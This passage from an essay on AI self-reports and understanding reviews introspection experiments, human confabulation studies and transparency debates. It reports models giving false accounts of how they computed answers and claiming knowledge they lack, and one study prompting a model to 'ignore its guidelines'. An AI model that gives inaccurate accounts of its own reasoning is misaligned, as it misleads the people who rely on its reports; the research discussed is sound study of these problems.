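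Song and colleagues then tested four newer models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model to write factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and to judge whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature used to generate its own sentences and those of the other models. The models did no better than chance, and they were no more accurate about their own temperature than other models were.

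Comșa and Shanahan could answer that people may learn about themselves in the same way, as Carruthers thinks. But they also acknowledge that a different model could continue a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. That model could judge the temperature from the elephant sentence just as well. The stricter definition is more useful for deciding whether it is worth asking a model about itself.

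A language model's failure to report its temperature setting is weak evidence about introspection in general. The program running the model applies the temperature after the network has calculated how likely each word is, so the network never has direct access to the setting. A model could fail this test and still be able to report states that its layers compute.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

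Observer comparisons on other subjects have given mixed results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations, such as whether their answer to a question would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The researchers also trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour, but it predicted that behaviour less accurately than the first model did. According to Comșa and Shanahan, the first model's advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

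*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, compared models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. If a model consulted its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a closely similar model. Models appeared to show this advantage, but little of it remained once the researchers accounted for similarity between models.

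Models may nevertheless predict themselves better than other models can, even without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested about ten models on tasks such as predicting one of the first ten words of their own reply, or identifying which of five similar questions had led them to write a given answer. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But unlike the predictors in Binder's study, the other models hadn't been trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting. This put them at a disadvantage similar to that of Nisbett and Bellows's observers.

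Naphade and colleagues also asked models to predict, without reasoning first, which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer than its quick answers to the answers it gave after reasoning at length, so the predictions weren't just its quick answers repeated.

Even a clear advantage in predicting its own behavior would not show that a model observes its own states. A model can predict what it would do by running much of the same computation, as a person can guess whether a joke will make her laugh by telling it to herself. This gives the model privileged access to the result but no knowledge of how it got there.

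An outside observer can sometimes match a model's reports about itself. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby "I hate you", with labels calculated from the model's own activations. The model learned from these examples to label new sentences, which the researchers took as a sign that it could monitor its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) gave a version of the task to simple statistical classifiers that saw only the numbers representing the words, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model. In another version, Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

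Singh and colleagues got a result similar to the one for ratings of the job applicant's intelligence. They tested how strongly a model sticks to a remembered fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a text says that it's Rome. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" predicted how strongly the model would stick to the fact at least as well as the model itself did.

### Injecting a concept

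Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the model's internal state without changing the text, so that an outsider who sees only the text cannot infer the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests several Claude models this way and sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its internal state introspective.

To count as introspective, a model's description of its own state must be accurate, which Claude's story about carrying was not. It must also be grounded, meaning that the state causes the description and that a different state would have led to a different one. A model that calls itself a language model because its developers trained it to do so is accurate but not grounded. The third condition is internality, meaning that the state influences the description inside the network, without going through text the model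 has already written. A model that guesses its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote about elephants doesn't meet this condition.

Lindsey calls the fourth condition metacognitive representation. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to write "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may start with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" only because of the inclination. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model did not represent anything about its own state before writing the word. To meet the fourth condition, the model needs an internal state that represents the inclination, and its answer must come from that state.

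Lindsey asks the model to talk about bread, records its activations just before it replies, and subtracts the average activations for many other words. The remaining pattern should represent bread in particular. He then tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, he adds the bread pattern to the activations in one layer.

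A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. Without the rule about order, the model could write about bread for no reason and then infer from its own text that something was wrong. This happened on some trials. In one, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that it felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

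Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 concepts. That rate came from the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The model never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses, but it missed or misreported most injections. In one trial with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could take over its replies completely. After a strong injection of "vegetables", it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

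Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations. The injections didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. An injected concept might also have led the model to claim a detection because that let it talk about the concept, so he told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. The model did far worse when he didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 replies then suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

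Another experiment resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if it were the model's reply to something unrelated, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from just before the inserted word, it accepted the word as its own. Its judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on whether "bread" fitted the conversation. Johansson and Hall's participants would have noticed more of the swapped faces if they had made a similar check.

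The successful replies also included details that nobody could verify, such as the claim that an injected thought seemed to stand out unnaturally. Lindsey says the models may have invented these details, and that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

### Something is wrong, but what?

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injections with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), using two of the largest models whose internals are open to outside researchers, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Like Claude, these models never reported an injection when there was none. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen detected 54% of the injections in the best layers and Llama detected 32%. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time in any layer.

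The models' wrong answers suggest how they reached the right ones. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, as "cake" is to "bread". Instead, the mistakes were common, concrete and pleasant words. Correct answers came later in the reply, after an average of up to 43 words, compared with about 12 for wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections into the later layers.

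Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot tell what it is. The continuing injection then pushes some of them towards the right word, as it pushed Lindsey's imaginary model towards "love". They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. On this reading, a reply such as "I detect a thought about bread" may be introspective only in its first half.

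The evidence that models can detect thoughts injected into them isn't secure. At many layers, the models were as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. The researchers interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of their paper. They now rely on settings where the model says yes more often about itself than about another model. But in one such setting, Qwen still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts in itself more often than it agreed with either of these statements, so a habit of agreeing probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it clearly contributes to the results.

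Singh and colleagues question whether the models in Lindsey's experiment recognise tampering or only notice that something is unusual. In that experiment, a model's activations are unusual exactly when someone has tampered with them, so a model that responded to anything unusual would score the same as one that recognised tampering. The researchers added a third type of trial, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. Both models still failed to tell these trials from injections when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer.

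These results weaken the specific claim that models can detect interference with their activations. They don't show that Claude would fail in the same way, because the researchers couldn't alter its activations. Singh and colleagues think models could probably learn to tell the two kinds of trial apart, but that even this wouldn't prove introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large would be accurate and grounded, without representing anything about the system's own thinking.

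In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues used a version of the test in which the model has to say where the injection is. They showed three fairly small models a text with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or nowhere, and asked for the label or "none". They scored only the first thing the model would write, so it couldn't draw on its own reply and no second model had to judge the answer. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words.

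| Model | Right word named after an injection | "None" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The results look much better than Lindsey's, but the task is easier because the model doesn't have to name the concept. The researchers also used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were common in some versions. When the digits were shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

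Zou and colleagues then traced these answers to some of the network's attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another. One group, the "gate heads", affects whether the model reports a change. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model more often answered "none", even when information about the location was still available. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" help select the word. When the researchers redirected these heads to a different word, that word usually became the model's most frequent answer.

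This is strong evidence that the answers are grounded and internal. It also partly answers the objection that models just react to odd text. When the researchers put the concept words among the ten and injected nothing, the models rarely picked them out. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is compatible with introspection, provided that the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. But a burglar alarm can show which room has an open window without representing anything about itself, and using separate parts to detect the open window and to locate it doesn't make the alarm more introspective. The findings so far support the first three of Lindsey's conditions better than the fourth.

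### Training models to report

Nobody trained Claude to describe how it adds, so its mistake might reflect its training more than the limits of language models. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights, such as a high weight on one feature of a product and a low weight on another. The models could report these weights with some accuracy, and further training in reporting made them more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense.

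This study resembles the one in which people made a hundred choices between homes, and it has the same limitation. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett's group acknowledged the models might be reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their choices as they made them.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) examines how such reports become accurate. The researchers trained models to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. A model might learn from examples how much Gregor Samsa cares about a washing machine's noise, price and three other features. The researchers never stated these weights or trained the models to report them. They asked for reports in separate conversations, so that a model couldn't work out its weights by reading its own earlier choices.

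The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose by the intended weights before it learned to report accurately how it chose. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller versions of the model learned to choose almost as well but never learned to report accurately. In two of them, the correlation between reports and choices ended up negative, so they tended to report higher weights where the weights they had used were lower.

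Atkinson and colleagues think the difference lies in where the network stores the weights. In the later version of the large model, the relevant information was five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough to be used by the parts of the network that put things into words. They tested this on a medium-sized model whose reports were normally inaccurate. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

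They also tested whether a model used the same parts of its network to choose and to report. In 32 pairs of specially trained models that chose about equally well, they calculated how much each part contributed to each task and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The test is a promising way to check whether a report depends on what it describes, because it doesn't require anyone to read the report. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't yet show whether a particular model's report has that dependence. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator".

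Training can also give models an advantage over outsiders. Atkinson and colleagues cite work by Belinda Li and colleagues, who found that a model needs considerably fewer examples to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain another model. So training improves self-explanation, at least for the kinds of report that researchers have trained and can check. We have less reason to expect it to help where nobody knows the right answer, because training could as easily reward whatever sounds convincing.

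### Which reports to trust

Language models report most accurately on lasting facts about how they behave. They can report the weights they have learned to use, and Lederman and Mahowald also mention research by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to take risks could describe this tendency when asked. Models can also be trained to predict, with some success, whether they know the answer to a question. Lindsey notes that without such training, they sometimes claim knowledge they don't have or deny knowledge they do have.

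Models' reports about how they reached a particular answer are much less reliable. A model may leave out a hint that changed its answer, or describe a calculation that it didn't perform. Reports of a momentary internal state can be accurate, but the best evidence comes from injections, which don't occur in ordinary use, and even then models usually fail to say what the state is about. Nobody has yet shown that claims to feel something, such as the emotional responses that some injections led Claude to describe, depend on anything in the network that matches the description.

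Accurate reports will also become harder to interpret. The study of how Claude adds is public, and later models may have been trained on it. If one of them reports that it added 36 and 59 by estimating the total while working out the last digit separately, it may well be right. To find out whether it was reporting its own calculation or repeating what it had learned about another model's, researchers would have to change the calculation and see whether the report changed too.

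## What follows for machines if people fail the same test?

Claude added 36 and 59 correctly and then claimed to have carried a one, which it hadn't. Many people would take this as a sign that it doesn't understand addition. But people who solved Maier's problem of the two cords also gave false accounts of how they had done it, and nobody thinks they failed to understand their own solution. The argument from human error turns this comparison into four steps:

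1. People understand many things.
2. People often cannot say accurately how they reach the answers that show their understanding.
3. An accurate process explanation is therefore not necessary for understanding.
4. A machine's false process explanation therefore does not show that it lacks understanding.

Almost everyone agrees that people understand many things. It is less certain that they often can't say how they reach their answers, since Morris and colleagues found that people could describe their own choices fairly well. But one clear case of someone who understands and misreports the process would be enough for the argument. The misreported steps have to be at about the level of carrying the one, and they have to matter to the person's understanding, which they don't in many of the experiments.

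### Misreporting the process that matters

The shoppers who denied that position had influenced them were choosing between identical stockings, which takes no understanding. Maier's participants don't excuse Claude either, because they made a different kind of mistake. They were wrong about where their idea had come from, while Claude misdescribed the calculation that produced its answer.

Children doing arithmetic are a closer match. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) gave German second graders problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the last two numbers cancel. The researchers timed each answer and immediately asked the child how they had got it. Siegler (2006) explains in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* that some children answered within four seconds and showed no sign of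 calculating, yet said that they had added and subtracted. Children of that age can't add and subtract that quickly, so the researchers concluded that they had used the shortcut without realising it.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported it. They took 12 seconds on average on the three problems before they first used it, and then less than 3 seconds once they did. Faster calculation can't easily explain so sudden a drop. The children also had the words to describe the shortcut, since 80% of them reported it within five problems of first using it, according to *Unconscious Insights*. Some may have known about it from the start and kept quiet because they thought that skipping the sum was cheating. The experiment can't completely rule this out, although their worry would have had to pass very soon.

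These children misreported a step of the right size, the one that used the principle. The remaining question is whether they understood the principle. Some children practised only A + B − B problems for several sessions. They later used the shortcut more often on new problems, including ones like A + B + B, where it gives the wrong answer. They may have learned little more than to say the first number. The other children practised an equal mix of A + B − B and A + B − C problems. In the second kind, the first number is usually the wrong answer, yet almost all of these children discovered the shortcut too. To use it correctly, they had to notice whether the last two numbers matched. Noticing this is at least the beginning of understanding why the shortcut works, and they did it while still telling the researchers that they had added and subtracted.

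A defender of the report version could require only that people who understand something can eventually report their method. Most of the children would pass. But it is hard to see what they gained in understanding between using the shortcut and reporting it. Siegler and a colleague built a computer simulation of the children in which the difference is mostly practice. A simulated child can describe a method only when the number of times it has used the method, multiplied by the method's average time, passes a threshold. A 12-second calculation scores 12 on its first use, while a 3-second shortcut needs four uses to reach the same score. This rule is an assumption that helps the simulation behave like the children, and nobody has measured it directly. It agrees with Ericsson and Simon's view that people have little to report about steps that go by too fast to notice.

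Children who could report the shortcut hadn't necessarily mastered it either. Of those who had practised only A + B − B problems, fewer than 35% used it on each of the first four problems of the next weekly session. By the end of that session, more than 90% were using it again.

The children's case is good evidence that understanding doesn't require accurate process explanations. The last step of the argument, that a false report doesn't show a lack of understanding, depends on what "show" means. If it means "prove", the step follows, since something that can understand without an accurate report can also understand with a false one. If it means "give any reason to think", the step doesn't follow, because people who understand may still give accurate reports more often than people who don't. A false report would then be a reason for doubt, though not a conclusive one.

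### What the argument leaves open

Even when the argument succeeds, it only removes an objection to machine understanding. A programmer could write a short program that adds two numbers and prints "I carried the one" after every sum. Its report would often be false. That wouldn't prove that the program doesn't understand addition, but nobody would have any reason to think it does, even knowing that German schoolchildren make similar errors.

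It also doesn't follow that models' reports are as reliable as people's. Both can be wrong, and one could still be far more reliable than the other. People described their own choices better than paid observers did. Models have predicted their own behavior better than other models could in some tests but not in others, and nobody has given people and models the same test under the same conditions.

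The study of the shortcut illustrates why it is wrong to conclude, as some people do, that everybody's reports are worthless. Siegler and Stern relied on the children's reports, together with timings and videotapes, to work out which method each child had used, and Siegler cites earlier evidence that such reports are valid in children as young as five. The errors were also concentrated just before children first reported the shortcut. Children used it without reporting it on only 9% of problems in the whole experiment, but those who practised on A + B − B problems alone did so on 80% of the three problems before their first report. A teacher who believed her pupils would seldom have been wrong, except with those who had just discovered the shortcut.

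### Adding the way people say they add

The same children are a problem for the human-likeness version of the standard, which compares how machines solve problems with how people say they solve them. A machine that solved 18 + 24 − 24 by noticing that the 24s cancel out would fail, even though the children used the same shortcut, because they at first said they had solved it another way.

We could repair the standard by basing it on how people actually think, but that is hard to establish even for the simplest sums. Most psychologists have thought that adults remember the answer to 3 + 2. Barrouillet and Thevenot proposed instead that adults still count, but so quickly that they don't notice and would probably tell a researcher they had remembered the answer. The dispute continues. If Barrouillet and Thevenot are right, most adults who say "I just know it" are wrong about how they do one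 of the first sums they learned, even though they understand it perfectly well.

Asking people how they do sums can also change how they do them. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, warned about this problem in studies that rely on people's reports of their arithmetic. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, had 64 adults multiply single digits, told them sometimes to be fast and sometimes to be accurate, and asked half of them to describe their methods. The instructions most influenced people who were less fluent at arithmetic. Someone who would normally just remember that 7 × 8 is 56 might work it out from 7 × 7 because she knows she will have to describe something. She would then be accurately reporting a method she used only because she was asked.

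Something similar can happen with language models, since the steps a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer. A model might carry the one when it has to show its working and use Claude's two parallel paths when it doesn't, so an accurate report of how it added on one occasion could be wrong about the other.

Claude doesn't add the way schools teach, and that could be a reason to doubt its understanding if its method lacked something that understanding requires. But a defender of the human-likeness version would have to say what is missing, not just point out that people don't describe themselves as adding that way.

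### Where the words come from

Children and models may make similar mistakes for different reasons. A child who mistakenly says she added and subtracted has usually done so before, and within a few problems she will probably notice that she has stopped. A model has been trained on an enormous number of explanations people wrote about themselves, and it could produce a fluent explanation of its process from that training alone, whatever happened inside it.

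In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced one kind of self-report to the text used to train language models. She studied what small models write about whether they are conscious, using two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published intermediate versions. She also counted how often certain phrases occur in training text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of an older collection, and occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer one. It occurs about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers use to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant.

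The finished assistant's answers changed with the request. When Šekrst asked it whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times out of 25. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times out of 25. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning.

Šekrst argues that a system's report is evidence of the state it describes only if the report is about that system and the state helped cause it. She compares a report that fails the causal condition with a recording of someone saying it is raining. The sentence may have been true when recorded, but playing the recording is not evidence of today's weather. Developers often train models by having people choose the better of two answers. Those people can't see the model's internal states, so they would reward the same denial of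 consciousness whether it was true or false.

Her conclusion applies to denials as much as to claims, including denials of understanding. Models sometimes write that they only predict text and don't really understand anything, and people who distrust a model's claims to understand often quote these denials with approval. If developers trained the model to write the denials, they are no better as evidence than the claims.

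Where a sentence was learned doesn't by itself settle whether it reports a real process. A pupil learned the words "I carried the one" from somebody else, and she can still use them to report what she did. Šekrst accepts that people learn to talk about their feelings, and says that we can trust this talk because we have independent evidence that it depends on their states. We therefore need to know whether a report would have been different if the process had been different. Claude's explanation of its sum probably wouldn't have been, but some of the reports that researchers tested by injecting concepts seem to depend on the process in this way. Šekrst's evidence comes from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and concerns consciousness, not arithmetic. It shows how training can produce a self-report even if the state it describes plays no part, but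 not that training always does so.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* goes further and argues that what models write about their outputs doesn't accurately reflect the process behind them. The author calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside that process, but thinks they can still help readers think critically. The argument fits Claude's story about carrying, but the "cannot" in the title is too strong, since the models Plunkett and colleagues trained could report their own weights with some accuracy. An exoplanation can also be a good subject explanation, wherever the model got it from.

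In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that models imitate people so well that we have to ask whether their reports are any evidence of a mental life before we ask how reliable they are. She also argues that models can't introspect, because there is no lasting subject whose states they could report. She compares their reports to a fictional character's diary, which can be detailed even though the character never existed. If she is right, models' reports shouldn't be called introspective. But her argument doesn't address understanding, and a system might understand addition without being a lasting subject.

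### Explanations as commitments

Another reason to treat people's explanations with more respect is that people tend to live up to them. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant and says he had too little experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will want to know why. She therefore has a reason to apply the standard she stated, even if she really rejected him for something else, such as his accent. Some philosophers call this "mindshaping", meaning that when people describe their own minds, they also take on an obligation to think and act accordingly.

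Later studies of choice blindness offer some support. When researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, those who had explained a switched choice tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate political statements, then misled some of them about which position they had supported. Many accepted the false answer as their own and gave reasons for it. A week later their attitudes were still different, especially if they had given reasons.

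These people reported their original choices inaccurately, although what they said became truer afterwards. If a pupil falsely claims to have carried the one in a sum, carrying it in every later sum doesn't make that claim true. But a teacher who wants to know whether she understands addition cares more about the later sums, and a stated reason may help to predict them.

It's unclear how much mindshaping brings people's decisions into line with the reasons they give. Its defenders point out that people rarely accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, and infer that people mostly act in line with them. But people rarely check, so a manager who gives "too little experience" as her reason fifty times a year could be inconsistent for a long time before anyone compared the cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether human explanations predict later decisions better than machine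 explanations do.

The contrast between people and machines is also less sharp for language models than for older systems. Philosophers have usually drawn it with pairs of programs in mind, one that makes a decision and another that explains it afterwards and can't influence the first. A language model writes both the answer and the explanation, and the explanation stays in its input for the rest of the conversation. If it writes that it always rounds to the nearest ten before adding, that sentence may well affect how it does the next sum. But a person's commitments normally last longer, since the model usually starts a new conversation without the sentence and has no colleagues who remember what it said.

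### Could machines be better at it?

Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *Introspective Machines* that language models may be able to introspect, and may even do it better than people. They reject several objections, including that training distorts models' self-reports, that models deny having an inner life, and that models only mimic language. They also suggest that models' superior processing and pattern recognition could give them more sophisticated theories of mind than people have, and so make them more reliable about themselves.

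If Nisbett and Wilson were right that people explain themselves by applying a theory of how people think, then whoever has the better theory should give better explanations. But the theory has to be about the right kind of mind. Models learn about minds mostly from what people have written about people, and when Claude explained how it had done a sum, it described how a pupil adds instead of how it had added. A model that got better at describing people could therefore become more convincing about itself without becoming more accurate.

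A model could explain itself better if it had learned a good theory of language models from published research. But an outsider who had read the same research could explain the model equally well, so the model's reports would be useful only as expert opinion, like a doctor's reading of her own X-ray.

Perez and Long (2023) make a more cautious proposal in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. They think that current models' self-reports mostly reflect imitation and training incentives. They would train models to answer many questions about themselves whose answers researchers already know, hoping that the models would learn to consult their internal states and keep doing so for questions nobody can check. They point out that reports needn't be infallible to be useful, since scientists rely on fallible human reports when they study consciousness. It would be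 hard to find out whether the training had worked, because researchers would be relying on the model's reports where they had no other way to learn about its internal states.

### One standard or two?

Lawyers and philosophers have had a similar dispute about algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or bail. Many people want these systems to be transparent, so that anyone affected can learn how they reached a decision. Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), reply that critics often ask more of machines than of people. A loan officer may respond to an applicant's clothes and grooming within seconds and later give respectable financial reasons. We generally accept such reasons from people without demanding to see how their brains work. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think a short account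 of the main reasons should usually be enough.

Zerilli and colleagues are particularly worried that we might sacrifice accuracy for transparency. In 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in some fields, even if these were less powerful and less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that the people who now make decisions in those fields couldn't meet the same requirement. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports a similar argument from another group of researchers, who say that we "delude ourselves to understand" human decision-makers. The magazine accepts their point, but adds that the argument depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which someone has to show for each use.

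Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), defend a double standard that demands more transparency from algorithms than from people, but only in two kinds of situation. This is compatible with much of what Zerilli and colleagues say. Even if people are opaque, their errors may be easier to anticipate than an algorithm's because people are more familiar to us. A borrower can guess that a loan officer will prefer a clean shirt, but she has little chance of guessing which of several thousand details in her records will make an algorithm less likely to approve her loan.

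The two sides disagree about when we should let a system make decisions, which is a different question from whether it understands. A bank might reasonably use an accurate algorithm that understands nothing about money, or refuse to use one that understands a great deal but makes rare, disastrous mistakes. Still, the dispute suggests how to treat people and machines fairly. It would be arbitrary to say that a machine must accurately explain how it reached an answer to count as understanding, but a person need not. We could still reasonably give the same explanation more weight when it comes from a person, if people's explanations are better evidence of whether the speaker understands.

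### The same explanation from a person and a model

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an examiner asks why carrying works in addition. A good explanation comes from 80% of the people who understand it and 10% of those who don't. Among models, the figures are 90% and 70%, because even the models that don't understand have read so many good explanations. The examiner starts with even odds, as if testing 100 people who understand and 100 who don't, and the same numbers of models.

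| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanations from the 100 that understand | 80 | 90 |
| Good explanations from the 100 that don't | 10 | 70 |
| Chance of understanding after a good explanation | 80 out of 90, or 89% | 90 out of 160, or 56% |
| Chance of understanding after a poor explanation | 20 out of 110, or 18% | 10 out of 40, or 25% |

The models explain better than the people in both groups, yet a good explanation from a model hardly moves the examiner's estimate from 50%. She applies the same rule to people and models. The results differ only because people and models that don't understand produce good explanations at different rates.

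She learns more from a poor explanation than from a good one, since a poor one lowers the chance that the model understands from 50% to 25%. People's suspicion of a model that explains something badly therefore has some basis. The argument from human error is right that a poor explanation doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because 10 of the 40 models that gave one do understand, but it would be a mistake to ignore the 30 that don't.

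The examiner could ask the models for more explanations. If the explanations were independent, a model would have to give nine good ones in a row before she could be as confident in it as in a person who has given one. In practice they wouldn't be, because a model that has read a good explanation of carrying has probably read good explanations of borrowing and long division too. She would do better to ask about something that is unlikely to appear in any textbook, which might bring the 70% down.

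With real models, she would first have to find the percentages. To count how many models explain well without understanding, she would need to know which models understand, and she couldn't use their explanations to decide that.

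## Can performance show that a system understands?

The examiner needs to tell which models understand carrying without relying on how well they explain it. She could look at what else they can do, as teachers do with pupils. A girl who finds the mistake in a classmate's sum, and who works out for herself that 60 minutes carry over as one hour when she adds times, understands carrying better than a boy who can only recite the rule. Since the early days of computers, philosophers have disagreed about whether such performance could show that a machine understands anything.

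### An oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which. A year earlier, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had asked for inner experience as well as performance. He said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it.

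Turing answered that Jefferson's standard, taken to its extreme, would leave nobody able to tell whether other people think. The only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks would be to be that machine or person. People avoid the problem with what Turing calls a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to accept similar evidence from a machine rather than doubt everyone else's mind. But people also have a reason to believe in other people's minds that doesn't apply to a machine, which is that other people have brains like their own. Turing's reply therefore works against someone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that experience has nothing to do with understanding.

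Turing says that examiners already play a version of the imitation game when they hold an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagines one for a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

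The examiner asks only about the poem and what would happen if somebody changed it, never about how the machine wrote the line, so the machine has to give subject explanations, not process explanations. A gramophone record of someone reading a sonnet would fail at the first question, and a script would be hard to prepare because each question depends on the previous answer.

How much an oral examination reveals depends on the examiner, though. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a short program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. She wasn't trying to expose the program's limits, and people who did try usually succeeded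 quickly.

### Understanding as an ability

Turing used performance as evidence of thought. Gilbert Ryle connected the two more closely in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He thought that when we call someone intelligent or say that they understand chess, we are mostly describing what they can and would do, not reporting a hidden event before each move. He compared such abilities to the brittleness of glass. Calling a glass brittle means that it breaks easily, and Ryle denied that brittleness is a further thing inside the glass that makes it break.

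On this view, one good performance isn't enough to show understanding. In one of Ryle's examples, a drunk player makes the one chess move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules. They can tell from those moves that he couldn't do it again, without knowing what went through his head.

Ryle also argued against the idea that people must consult a rule before they can act intelligently. People can consult a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting another rule, they could never get started. At some point, they must be able to act intelligently without consulting a rule. The German children who used a shortcut in arithmetic before they could report it fit this account well.

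In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett offers a different standard, on which we credit a system with beliefs or understanding when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Someone playing a chess computer can't work out its next move from its circuits, but she can predict it fairly well by assuming that the computer knows the rules, wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen. Dennett contrasts this with a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, but we would predict its behaviour just as well by treating it as a heavy piece of furniture.

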